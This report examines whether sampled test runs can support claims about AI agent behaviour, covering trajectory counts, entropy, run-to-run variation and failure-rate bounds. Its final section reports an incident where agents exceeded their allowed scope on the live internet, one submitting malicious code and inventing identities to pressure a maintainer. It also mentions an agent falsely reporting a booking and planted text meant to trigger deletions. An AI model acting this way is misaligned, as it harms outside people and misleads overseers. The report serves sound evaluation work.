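# Can sampled tests cover the behaviour of AI agents? Trajectories, coverage and what to count

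## What an evaluation of an AI agent samples

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the model chooses again. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and look after computer systems. To evaluate an agent, testers give it a job, let it work and judge the result. Testing a chatbot on a single question takes one prompt and one reply, but an agent may take forty actions on one job, each dependent on the results of earlier ones, and it will seldom do the same job the same way twice. Testers therefore see only a sample of the ways the job can go, and must work out what that sample can tell them about the rest.

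The question matters because agents now complete long tasks without anyone checking each action. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention by October 2026, up from 23% in March. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, so the agents may take much less time. The figures come from OpenAI itself, and for an earlier set, in its *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports actual running time. The median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026.

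### A maintenance agent and its steps

Suppose a company lets an agent handle maintenance tickets on one of its servers. One ticket might read, "The disk with the web server's logs is nearly full. Please free some space. Logs older than 90 days can go." The agent has 40 steps, and at each step it can read something, edit something, run a program, ask a person, or delete something. Actions are classified by their effect, so running a script that empties a folder counts as a deletion. The company is worried about one failure, the deletion of data that the ticket did not authorise, such as a folder of old invoices that somebody once saved next to the logs.

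Each step has two halves. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, supply a notation. At step k the model receives a context Cₖ, which holds all the messages so far, and generates a response Gₖ, usually an action. The environment, meaning the files, databases, websites and people outside the agent, then sends back a result Rₖ. One execution from start to end is a run, and the full ordered record of a run is its trajectory:

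τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

The sign ⊕ joins one piece of text to the next, and the horizon, K, is the number of steps. The maintenance agent's horizon of 40 is ordinary. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agents working on reported software issues often take more than 40 steps.

The state is the condition of the environment at one moment of a run, together with the history that the agent can see. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists what it contains (the user's goal, the conversation, retrieved or remembered material, the available tools, and the environment with its files and clock) and notes that on each call the model receives only the text that the software assembles from all this. On the server, the invoices are in their folder from the first step, but they enter the agent's history only if it opens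 the folder. Two runs can have identical servers at step 20 even though the agent has read the folder in only one of them, and the run in which it hasn't is much closer to the failure.

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history. It is determined jointly by the model and the software around it, called the scaffold or harness, which builds the prompts, offers the tools and passes results back. An evaluation score is therefore always a score for a model in a particular scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 on the same 500 programming tasks with two different scaffolds, and it solved 63.5% with one and 34.9% with the other.

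### What varies from run to run

Write h for the history, a for an action, o for the result that comes back, and π for the policy. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product:

P(trajectory) = P(task) × π(a₁ | h₁) × P(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × P(o₂ | h₂, a₂) × …

The π factors depend on the agent, while the other factors depend on its environment. These are the chance that this ticket arrives, which is the first factor, and the factors for the results. Changing the model or its scaffold changes only the π factors, although the new agent may reach situations that the old one never did.

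Most of the randomness that comes from the agent itself arises when its language model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw spreads. At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice it often does not. Hydari and Iqbal treat the serving of the model as a separate source of variation, because the numerical results can shift slightly with, for example, the other requests that a server processes in the same batch. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a slight shift can change which one the decoder takes.

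Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect of such small differences. They ran each of their 500 tasks ten times in twelve configurations, 60,000 runs in all, and compared the records token by token. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median point of divergence was token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair at temperature 0, the task was to change a class in Django, a web framework. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file at an assumed location, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

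Setting the temperature to 0 to get more consistent results may also change the agent being tested. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's results hardly changed. If the company runs its maintenance agent at temperature 1.0, tests at temperature 0 measure a policy it doesn't use.

The rest of the randomness lies outside the model. A database changes between two runs, a web service times out, or a log file grows. The seed, the number that fixes the decoder's random draws, controls none of these. It also doesn't control how people respond. When the maintenance agent asks an administrator about a folder, the administrator may look inside it or may type "go ahead" without checking. In tests, a second language model often plays the user, which adds another source of random text.

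How much variation between runs matters depends on what the tester wants to know. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested web-development agents in two configurations that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. Yet at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed on the first attempt in one configuration and failed in the other. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated a full test of two tool-using agents three times, each time with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent. The overall success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points for one agent and 0.70 for the other. The two findings are compatible, since flips in opposite directions cancel in a total. Variation between runs is therefore often acceptable to a tester comparing average scores, but a tester asking whether a particular ticket can end in a deletion learns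 little from one clean run of it.

### Tasks, runs and graders

The vocabulary of testing is fairly settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt. A suite is a collection of tasks. This report calls a trial a run. For the maintenance agent, a task consists of a ticket, a copy of a server in some starting condition, and a rule for judging what the agent did. Testers restore the copy before every run so that the agent doesn't start on a disk that an earlier run already cleaned.

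The three kinds of grader are code, language models with written criteria, and people. Code is inexpensive to run and repeatable, but it rejects valid solutions that its writer did not foresee. A model can grade open-ended work but does not always give the same verdict on the same work. *MM-ToolSandBox* had its model grader score one fixed set of trajectories three times, and the success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, about as large as those between complete repeats of the test. The comparison is rough because three repeats give only an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. Still, some of the apparent variation in an agent's performance may come from the grader.

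Results also depend on what the grader inspects. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. To detect unauthorised deletion, code can compare the server's files before and after the run and check the changes against a list of what the ticket allowed. That list is easy to write for a ticket about "logs older than 90 days" but hard for one about "tidy up the old stuff". Anthropic's test of a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a vague ticket fails it. But an agent would be expected to delete the wrong thing on vague tickets in particular, so a suite that leaves them out is easier to grade but less informative.

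### The population behind the sample

In statistics a population is the whole set of cases that a claim is about, and a sample is the part that someone examined. For an agent, the cases are runs. The population is every run that could occur when a given agent meets a given stream of tickets, server conditions and users, each weighted by its probability. The sample is the set of runs that the testers carried out. A failure rate is the probability that a run drawn from the stated population contains the failure, and it splits by task:

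failure rate = sum over tasks of P(task) × P(failure | task)

An invented example shows how much the failure rate depends on the first factor. Suppose nine tickets in ten are routine, and the agent makes an unauthorised deletion in one in 10,000 runs on them. The tenth concerns disk space, where the agent makes an unauthorised deletion in one run in 100. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1.1 in 1,000. If a tester finds disk-space tickets more interesting and builds a suite with half of each kind, the failure rate rises to about 5 in 1,000, even though the agent's behaviour is the same. Both rates are correct, but only the first describes the company's server.

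In practice, test suites are seldom random samples of how an agent is used. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but the pass rate on those tasks is weak evidence of the pass rate in actual use.

The unit that testers sample also changes the population. In its study of agent use, Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, but cautioned that such a sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls. The share of runs with an irreversible action is a different quantity. If each of a run's 40 steps independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 27% of runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.992⁴⁰). Real irreversible actions surely cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share could be far lower, and it can't be calculated from the per-call figure alone.

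Populations have also become very large. Soni's Reuters report of September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, describes one company's internal platform with about 30,000 agents at work at any one time and more than a billion decisions in August. Automatic screening blocked only about one in 47,000 of those decisions, but that still amounts to over 21,000 blocked actions in a month.

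### Estimating and covering

Testers have two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to estimate how often something happens in a population, such as the share of runs in which the maintenance agent deletes data it should have left alone. The other is to check coverage, meaning which kinds of situation the tests have reached. For example, they might check whether any test has included a ticket that names the wrong folder, a disk that fills up halfway through the job, or an administrator who never answers.

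Estimating a failure rate and covering the kinds of situation an agent can meet require different samples. An estimate needs runs drawn at random from the population, or at least with known probabilities. It can be good even if the sample misses most kinds of situation, because the missing kinds are mostly rare and contribute little to the rate. Coverage needs a list of kinds and at least one run for each, however rare. Suppose that one ticket in 5,000 arrives while the nightly backup is broken. A random sample of 1,000 tickets will miss that situation about 82% of the time. This barely affects the estimate of the overall failure rate, but a deletion made while the backup is broken can't be undone, unlike other deletions.

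A team whose agent passes all 50 of its hand-picked tests would be wrong to report that the agent is 100% reliable, because the 50 tickets weren't sampled from any larger set. A team with 10,000 clean runs on ordinary tickets would be wrong to conclude that it has seen what the agent does on other kinds of ticket. Testing a kind of situation once isn't enough to cover it either, because runs vary. In *WatchPoint*, 113 tasks got different verdicts in two runs, yet each would have counted as covered after a single run.

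Engineers have standard measures of test coverage for ordinary software. Statement coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests executed, and branch coverage is the share of branches at its decision points that the tests took. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted counterpart for agents. Teams instead use lists of edge cases, clusters of similar requests, or a sample of trajectories that someone reads. Statement coverage of a scaffold is a poor guide to how much of the agent's behaviour was tested, since the same few lines run at every step whatever the agent decides.

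Any measure of coverage therefore has to specify the unit whose tested share it counts. The unit might be a task, a state, a combination of test conditions, or a point at which the agent is about to choose its next action. Trajectories are the most numerous unit, though they seem a natural choice because they record everything that happened. Five possible actions at each of 40 steps already allow far more trajectories than anyone could run.

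## How the number of possible trajectories grows

The maintenance agent has five possible actions at each step, so two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, three allow 125, and 40 allow 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷. A billion runs every second since the Big Bang would have covered at most about a twentieth of the 40-step sequences.

The figure is too small in some ways. It treats every deletion as the same action, whether the agent deletes an old log or the invoices, and it ignores differences in how the environment responds. If each action could return either of two results, the count would be 2⁴⁰ times larger, about 10⁴⁰. Including runs that stop early adds little, because all the sequences shorter than 40 steps total only a quarter of the number of full-length ones.

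The horizon affects the number of possible trajectories most, because it is the exponent. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) sorted the tool calls in 143,209 recorded runs of coding agents into kinds such as searching, reading, editing and testing. On one set of 110 programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions per run, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 54.4 at the highest of four effort settings. With five options per action, those averages give about 10⁹ and 10³⁸ possible sequences. Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 actions at its lowest setting, so raising the effort from lowest to highest can multiply the count by about 10¹⁶.

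### The effective number of trajectories

Almost none of these sequences would ever occur. An agent with a disk-space ticket will nearly always start by checking what is using the disk, and it will hardly ever ask a person 40 times in a row. A useful count has to give likely sequences more weight than unlikely ones, and the standard tool for this is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the options at one step have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

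H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy H is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and 2.32 bits when all five actions are equally likely. An agent that takes one action 89% of the time and another 11% of the time has an entropy of half a bit. Raising 2 to the power H converts the entropy into an effective number of options, so half a bit corresponds to about 1.4 equally likely options. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) applies this idea to text from language models and compares the effective number to a fair die with the same total uncertainty as the model's uneven choice.

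The entropy of a whole run equals the entropy of the first step plus the average entropy of each later step, given the steps before it. At half a bit per step, 40 steps add up to 20 bits, so the effective number of trajectories is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. This calculation counts only the agent's own choices and assumes that the environment always gives the same result for the same action.

Even a million possible trajectories are hard to cover by sampling. If all of them are equally likely, any two runs have about a one in a million chance of matching. A sample of 1,000 runs contains 499,500 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5, and the sample will probably contain no repeats. The next run after the test has at most a 0.1% chance of matching any of the 1,000.

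The half bit is an assumption, though, and the answer is very sensitive to it:

| Uncertainty per step | Over 40 steps | Effective number of trajectories | Matching pairs expected in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 bits | 10 bits | 1,024 | 488 |
| 0.5 bits | 20 bits | about 1 million | 0.48 |
| 1 bit | 40 bits | about 1 trillion | 0.0000005 |
| 2.32 bits (all five actions equally likely) | 93 bits | about 9 × 10²⁷ | practically none |

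At an entropy of a quarter of a bit per step, more than 60% of new runs would repeat a trajectory from the sample. This share depends on how predictable the agent is and how finely the tester distinguishes its actions.

Yang and colleagues measure how predictable text is by calculating a branching factor, the effective number of options per token. Training a model to follow instructions cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a reply sometimes from about 12 to 1.2. Even with 1.2 options per token, there would be about 10⁷⁹ effective texts of 1,000 tokens. The branching factor usually fell as a reply went on, but unexpected text inserted into the context raised it again. They studied single replies, whereas an agent receives new text from its tools at every step, so its branching factor may well not fall as a chatbot's does.

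### Why some trajectories repeat more than others

A million equally likely trajectories is an idealisation. Shannon's information theory supports it for very long sequences from a stable source, where nearly all the probability falls on about 2ᴴ sequences with roughly equal probabilities. A language model doesn't fit this description as well, because its probabilities depend on everything it has written so far. Yang and colleagues rely on a weaker theorem, which relates the probability of a long text to the uncertainty along that text. Some trajectories can therefore be much more predictable than others.

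How often runs repeat a trajectory depends on a different quantity from entropy. Two independent runs both follow trajectory i with probability pᵢ², so the chance that they match is the sum of the squared probabilities, p₁² + p₂² + …. Squaring gives extra weight to common trajectories, so a skewed distribution produces more repeats than an even one with the same entropy.

Suppose the agent that chooses one action 89% of the time and another 11% of the time does so independently at each of 40 steps. Its entropy is still 20 bits, but the chance that two runs match is now (0.89² + 0.11²)⁴⁰, or about one in 6,100. On average, 1,000 runs would contain about 82 matching pairs instead of half a pair. More than half of the 82 pairs come from the most likely trajectory, in which the agent takes the more common action every time. That trajectory accounts for nearly 1% of all runs.

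The skew affects the number of repeats far more than the chance of seeing a new trajectory. In the same example, about 94% of later runs would still follow a trajectory that none of the 1,000 tested runs followed. Most of the other 6% would follow the most likely trajectory or one that differs from it at a single step.

Testers can estimate the sum of squares without knowing any of the probabilities by repeating a run several times and taking the share of pairs of runs that agree. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, prove that this share is an unbiased estimate for the agent's choice at a single state, and the same reasoning applies to whole trajectories. In one of their household simulations, five of ten runs began by looking around and five by walking to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs agreed and the estimate was 0.44. The negative logarithm of the sum of squares is the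 Rényi entropy of order two. For the skewed agent it is about 12.6 bits, compared with 20 bits of ordinary entropy.

### Sixty thousand runs on the same tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs, which show how much real runs differ. They ran each of 500 tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations, which combined three models (Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B retrained for coding; and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds and two temperatures. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues from open-source software projects with automated tests that check whether the agent's change fixed the problem. A run contained about 31 tool calls on average.

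At temperature 0, runs of the same task still diverged early, at most a few sentences later than at the usual temperature. For Qwen3-32B, the median point of divergence moved from token 9 to token 32. The standard deviation of the overall score was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the usual temperature in all six pairings of model and scaffold. For Qwen3-32B with the simpler scaffold, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

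In *Same Patient, Different Order*, however, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that two small models they ran on their own hardware reproduced their output exactly at temperature 0. Whether temperature 0 gives identical runs therefore seems to depend on how a provider serves the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that even with a reproducible decoder, a guardrail (a filter that checks the agent's requests) may route similar cases differently, and the provider may replace the model.

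The ten repeats also show how much a benchmark score can vary for an unchanged agent. The share of the 500 tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 21.4% in one pass and 26.4% in another. A developer who ran each version of an agent once could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

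Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many passes n each of two agents needs before a tester can reliably detect a true difference Δ between them, where σ is the standard deviation from pass to pass:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The constant 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes nine passes per agent, or 4,500 runs. Detecting a one-point gain takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula accounts for the noise from repeating the same 500 tasks, but not for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

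Outcomes varied much more on some tasks than on others. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If it had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. It must therefore succeed almost every time on some tasks and fail almost every time on others, even though its trajectories differ on all of them.

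The study's results may not hold for agents in commercial use. It tested three open-weight models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, and only on coding tasks. Both scaffolds keep the whole conversation in the context, whereas many products use compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary when the context fills up. Compaction could increase variation, because the generated summary can differ from run to run, or reduce it, because two different histories may be summarised in nearly the same few lines.

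### Wording and actions

A token-by-token comparison counts two runs as different as soon as one word differs. Such differences can matter. In the Django pair from the Bjarnason study, the wording that separated the successful run from the failed one came in the model's reasoning, before any action. But an agent may also phrase its reasoning in many ways and then take the same action, and only the actions matter to the server's owner.

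*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured wording and actions separately. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, but ten runs of a task produced only 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences of tools on average, depending on the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, agreement was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments, the details that the agent fills in, such as a date or a search query.

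In that study, success was significantly related to variation in the order of tools but not to variation in their arguments. The tasks probably explain part of this, because searches for "Alice" and "alice" found the same contact. The maintenance agent's success can depend entirely on the argument, because deleting a folder of old logs and deleting the folder of invoices use the same tool at the same point in the sequence.

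Longer tasks leave more room for trajectories to vary. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking up several documents. The agents had three tools and took four to five steps on average. Over ten runs of a question, the average number of distinct action sequences ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B, and questions with longer runs produced more of them. In a smaller trial at temperature 0, with five runs per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each followed a single sequence per question, but Llama still averaged 2.3.

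Mehta's counts allow a rough check on the assumption of half a bit per step. If all sequences were equally likely, 2.3 sequences over 5.1 steps would give an entropy of about a quarter of a bit per step, and 4.2 sequences over 4.7 steps would give a little under half a bit. Ten runs miss rare sequences, which biases these figures downward, while unequal frequencies bias them upward. Half a bit is still a reasonable order of magnitude for short tasks with few tools, but nobody can safely extend it to 40 steps of open-ended work on a server, where each command has many possible arguments.

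Exact matching can exaggerate the variety of trajectories because, as Ma and colleagues note, it treats a sequence with one inserted action as entirely new. In their household example, some runs began with an extra look around, but all ten later reached the same countertop and acted identically from there. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose faults in distributed systems, compared the first five commands of three runs per bug and counted even a harmless change in a command's flags as a difference. The first source file the agent opened was more informative. A fair share of repeated attempts started reading in different parts of the code, which could determine the explanation the agent went on to defend.

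Sometimes the actions that matter differ between runs as much as the rest of the record. Bellibatlu and colleagues had two models handle 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, five times each with identical inputs. They compared the requests that the agents sent at each turn, then the medical orders among those requests. In the most consistent arm, the trajectories differed on 28 of the 50 tasks and the orders on 3 of the 20 tasks that led to any order. In the least consistent arm, Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, the trajectories differed on all 50 tasks and the orders on all 43 that led to any. On 28 of those 43 tasks, the runs recorded a different code, value or dose. The benchmark's pass-or-fail verdict hid much of this variation, since all five runs failed on 22 of the 43 tasks. Both models are small and were run in compressed form, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger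 models.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also warn that the share of tasks with any difference between runs can only rise as testers add repeats. They therefore also report the share of pairs of runs whose orders differ, which was 8% in the steadiest arm and 78% in the least steady. This share is one minus the estimate of the sum of squares, and testers can use it to compare studies with different numbers of runs.

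An agent's working style can be quite stable even if it almost never repeats a trajectory. Badertdinov and Golubev compared agents on six measures of working style, such as the number of actions and the share of them spent exploring the code. When they split a single agent's runs into two random halves, the halves differed clearly on three or more measures in only 0.78% of splits. Pairs of different models with the same scaffold and nearly equal scores differed this much in 96.7% of cases.

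### The argument against sampled tests

The growth in trajectories suggests an argument against every evaluation that rests on a sample of runs:

1. Nearly every trajectory in deployment differs from every trajectory in the tests.
2. A test supports claims only about the trajectories that it exercised.
3. So sampled tests support almost no claim about deployment.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make a related but more cautious argument in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they conclude that an agent's test results "do not warrant the inference from tested to fielded behavior". They too treat the trajectory as the unit of behaviour, but their objection doesn't rest on the number of trajectories. They write that established methods never needed a list of every behaviour, only a space of behaviour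 that testers could bound or divide well enough for a sample to represent the whole. Agents meet this condition less well because they choose their own sources, act through tools and keep memories between sessions. Richard and colleagues also think that narrower claims remain possible, for example about missions with fixed bounds.

The three-line argument makes a broader claim, and its conclusion follows from its premises. The evidence for the first premise is strong if a trajectory means the full text of a run, since runs of the same task usually diverge within a few sentences. The evidence is weaker if a trajectory means a sequence of broad actions, and for a short task with three tools the premise is often false. The maintenance agent is much closer to the first case, because it takes 40 steps and has a whole file system of possible targets. Programmers have long faced the same growth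 in the number of possible paths through an ordinary program, which they call path explosion.

The second premise is a rule about what can serve as evidence, so counting trajectories doesn't support it. Under the same rule, a pollster couldn't draw any conclusion about voters they hadn't called, even though a random sample doesn't have to include everyone to give an estimate of a rate.

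## Estimating a failure rate without covering every trajectory

Like the pollster, a tester can generalise from a random sample, in this case of runs. Suppose the company randomly picks real maintenance tickets that its server has received and has the agent work on each one once, with a fresh copy of the server. A grader records 1 if the run contained an unauthorised deletion and 0 if it didn't. The average of these verdicts estimates the failure rate.

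Write f(τ) for the verdict on trajectory τ. The failure rate p is then a sum over all possible trajectories:

p = sum over τ of P(τ) × f(τ)

p is a single number between 0 and 1 even if the sum has 10²⁷ terms, and each random run gives a verdict of 1 with probability p. If two agents both fail in 3% of runs, their lists of verdicts are statistically indistinguishable, even if one has five possible trajectories and the other has 10²⁷. The same number of runs therefore measures both failure rates equally well.

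Wassily Hoeffding published a bound in 1963 on how far an average of this kind can stray from the true value. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for a sum of independent quantities that each lie within a known range. For n verdicts of 0 or 1 it becomes

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

where p̂ is the share of failures in the sample and t is the margin of error. The right-hand side contains the number of runs and the margin, but neither the number of possible trajectories nor the horizon. To limit the chance of an error above 2 percentage points to 5%, set 2 × exp(−2n × 0.02²) equal to 0.05. The solution is n = ln 40 / 0.0008, or about 4,600 runs.

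Hoeffding's bound holds for any failure rate, which makes it conservative. For the same margin, the usual bell-curve approximation needs about 2,400 runs if the true rate is 50%, and about 460 if it is 5%. Hoeffding's bound also doesn't require every run to have the same chance of failure, so the runs can be on different tickets.

The company can use the same runs to measure several kinds of failure. If it wants to estimate the rates of 100 kinds and be 95% confident that all 100 estimates are within 2 points, it can allow each estimate a 0.05% chance of a larger error. That takes n = ln 4,000 / 0.0008, or about 10,400 runs. This is little more than twice the number needed for one kind of failure, because the required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of kinds.

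So the second premise of the argument against sampled tests, that a test supports claims only about the trajectories it exercised, is false for claims about rates. It is much closer to true for claims that something never happens. No number of clean runs can show that the maintenance agent will never delete the invoices, since it may still do so on some very unlikely trajectory.

### Runs without a failure

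A margin of 2 points is of little use for a failure that should almost never happen. Often the sample contains no failures, and then a simpler calculation gives a much tighter limit. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is approximately 3/n. After 300 runs with no failures, the limit is about 1%, because an agent that failed in 1% of runs would have only a 4.9% chance of producing that result.

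Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula, which they credit to Hanley, to doctors who read or report complication rates of zero in samples of more than 30 patients. Hoeffding's bound alone would give an upper limit of about 7% after 300 clean runs, because it doesn't use the fact that verdicts vary less when failures are rare.

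The 5% describes the testing method. It isn't the probability that this particular agent fails more often than the limit, which would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand. A limit of 1% may not be reassuring. If the company's server receives 10,000 tickets a year, 300 clean runs are compatible with nearly 100 unauthorised deletions a year. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs, and plain sampling becomes impractical for even rarer failures.

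### One sample for many policies

The number of possible trajectories matters again when a tester wants to use one set of simulations to evaluate many agents. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) considers a planner who has a simulator and wants to choose the best of n policies. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of an agent that sees only part of its environment's state.) The planner could run each policy many times, but the number of runs would grow in proportion to n, because the runs of one policy may be of little use for judging another, since the two may soon choose different actions.

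Kearns and his co-authors propose a trajectory tree instead. The planner simulates one result for every possible action from the first state, then does the same from each resulting state until it reaches the horizon. The tree then contains one simulated outcome for every sequence of actions. A policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation follows a single path through the tree, and the result at the end of that path is a fair sample of how the policy performs. For a policy that chooses at random, the planner can attach a random number to each node in advance and use it to make the choice. Each tree therefore gives a result for every policy.

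They prove that the number of trees m needed to estimate all n policies to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is of the order of

m ≈ (V/ε)² × log(n/δ)

where V is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The size of the environment doesn't appear in the formula, and the number of policies appears only in the logarithm. The proof combines a bound like Hoeffding's with an allowance for n simultaneous estimates, as in the example of the 100 kinds of failure. With verdicts of 0 or 1, about 10,400 trees would put the failure rates of 100 agents within 2 points. For an infinite class of policies, Kearns and his co-authors replace log n with a term based on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of choices the class can produce.

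The size of each tree grows exponentially with its depth. With two actions, a tree of depth H has about 2ᴴ nodes. With the maintenance agent's five actions and 40 steps, it would have about 10²⁸, too many to build. Kearns and colleagues point out that a planner can build just the branches that the policy under consideration reaches. That is one path per tree, which takes no more work than an ordinary run.

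A tester with one fixed agent can therefore estimate its failure rate from ordinary runs, without the trees. The work grows exponentially when the goal is to estimate how any possible policy would have performed, which is a much broader question. A developer who changes an agent after testing it has to answer part of that question.

### Four conditions for the estimate

Hoeffding's bound and the rule of three depend on four conditions, and a larger sample doesn't compensate if one of them fails.

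The runs have to be drawn at random from the population the claim is about. If the company tests the agent on ordinary tickets, the result doesn't apply when an attacker plants misleading text on the server to get the invoices deleted. The attacker may choose a situation that ordinary tickets would produce once in a million runs.

The runs also have to be independent, meaning the result of one doesn't make a failure in another more or less likely. Ten runs on one ticket share whatever makes that ticket difficult, so they usually provide less information than ten runs on ten tickets. Runs can also influence each other directly, for example if they share a server that nobody restores between runs.

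The agent has to stay the same during and after the test. A company that rents its model from a provider may not notice when the provider replaces it.

Finally, the grader has to be reliable. If it misses half of all unauthorised deletions, 300 runs without a recorded failure limit the true rate to 2% instead of 1%. False alarms distort the estimate more when failures are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an unauthorised deletion and the grader wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. In 1,000 runs it will flag about eleven, ten of them wrongly. The estimated rate will be about eleven times too high, and adding runs will narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

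### Ten runs out of 122

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows how much these conditions matter. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In each run, an agent tried to solve a cyber range, a simulated computer network with a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

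Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. Wilson's 95% interval, a standard one for proportions, contains every rate that is less than 1.96 standard errors from the observed share, with the standard error calculated at that rate. Here the interval is about 4.5% to 14%, if the runs were independent. Hoeffding's bound gives a much wider margin of 12 percentage points either side.

The 8.2% is an average over models that behaved very differently. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted, two came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 from Mythos 5, so nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's. The intervals below use the same formula and again assume independence.

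| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

If AISI had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs, the overall figure would have been higher, though no model would have behaved differently. The row for Mythos 5 is more useful than the bottom row, which describes a mixture of models that no user would encounter. The five other models had about nine runs each on average. Nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%, so the table can't show that any one of these models has a low failure rate.

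The population is also narrow in other ways. AISI deliberately allowed the agents to use the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The interval therefore describes runs of these models, in these proportions, on two cyber ranges, under these conditions. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

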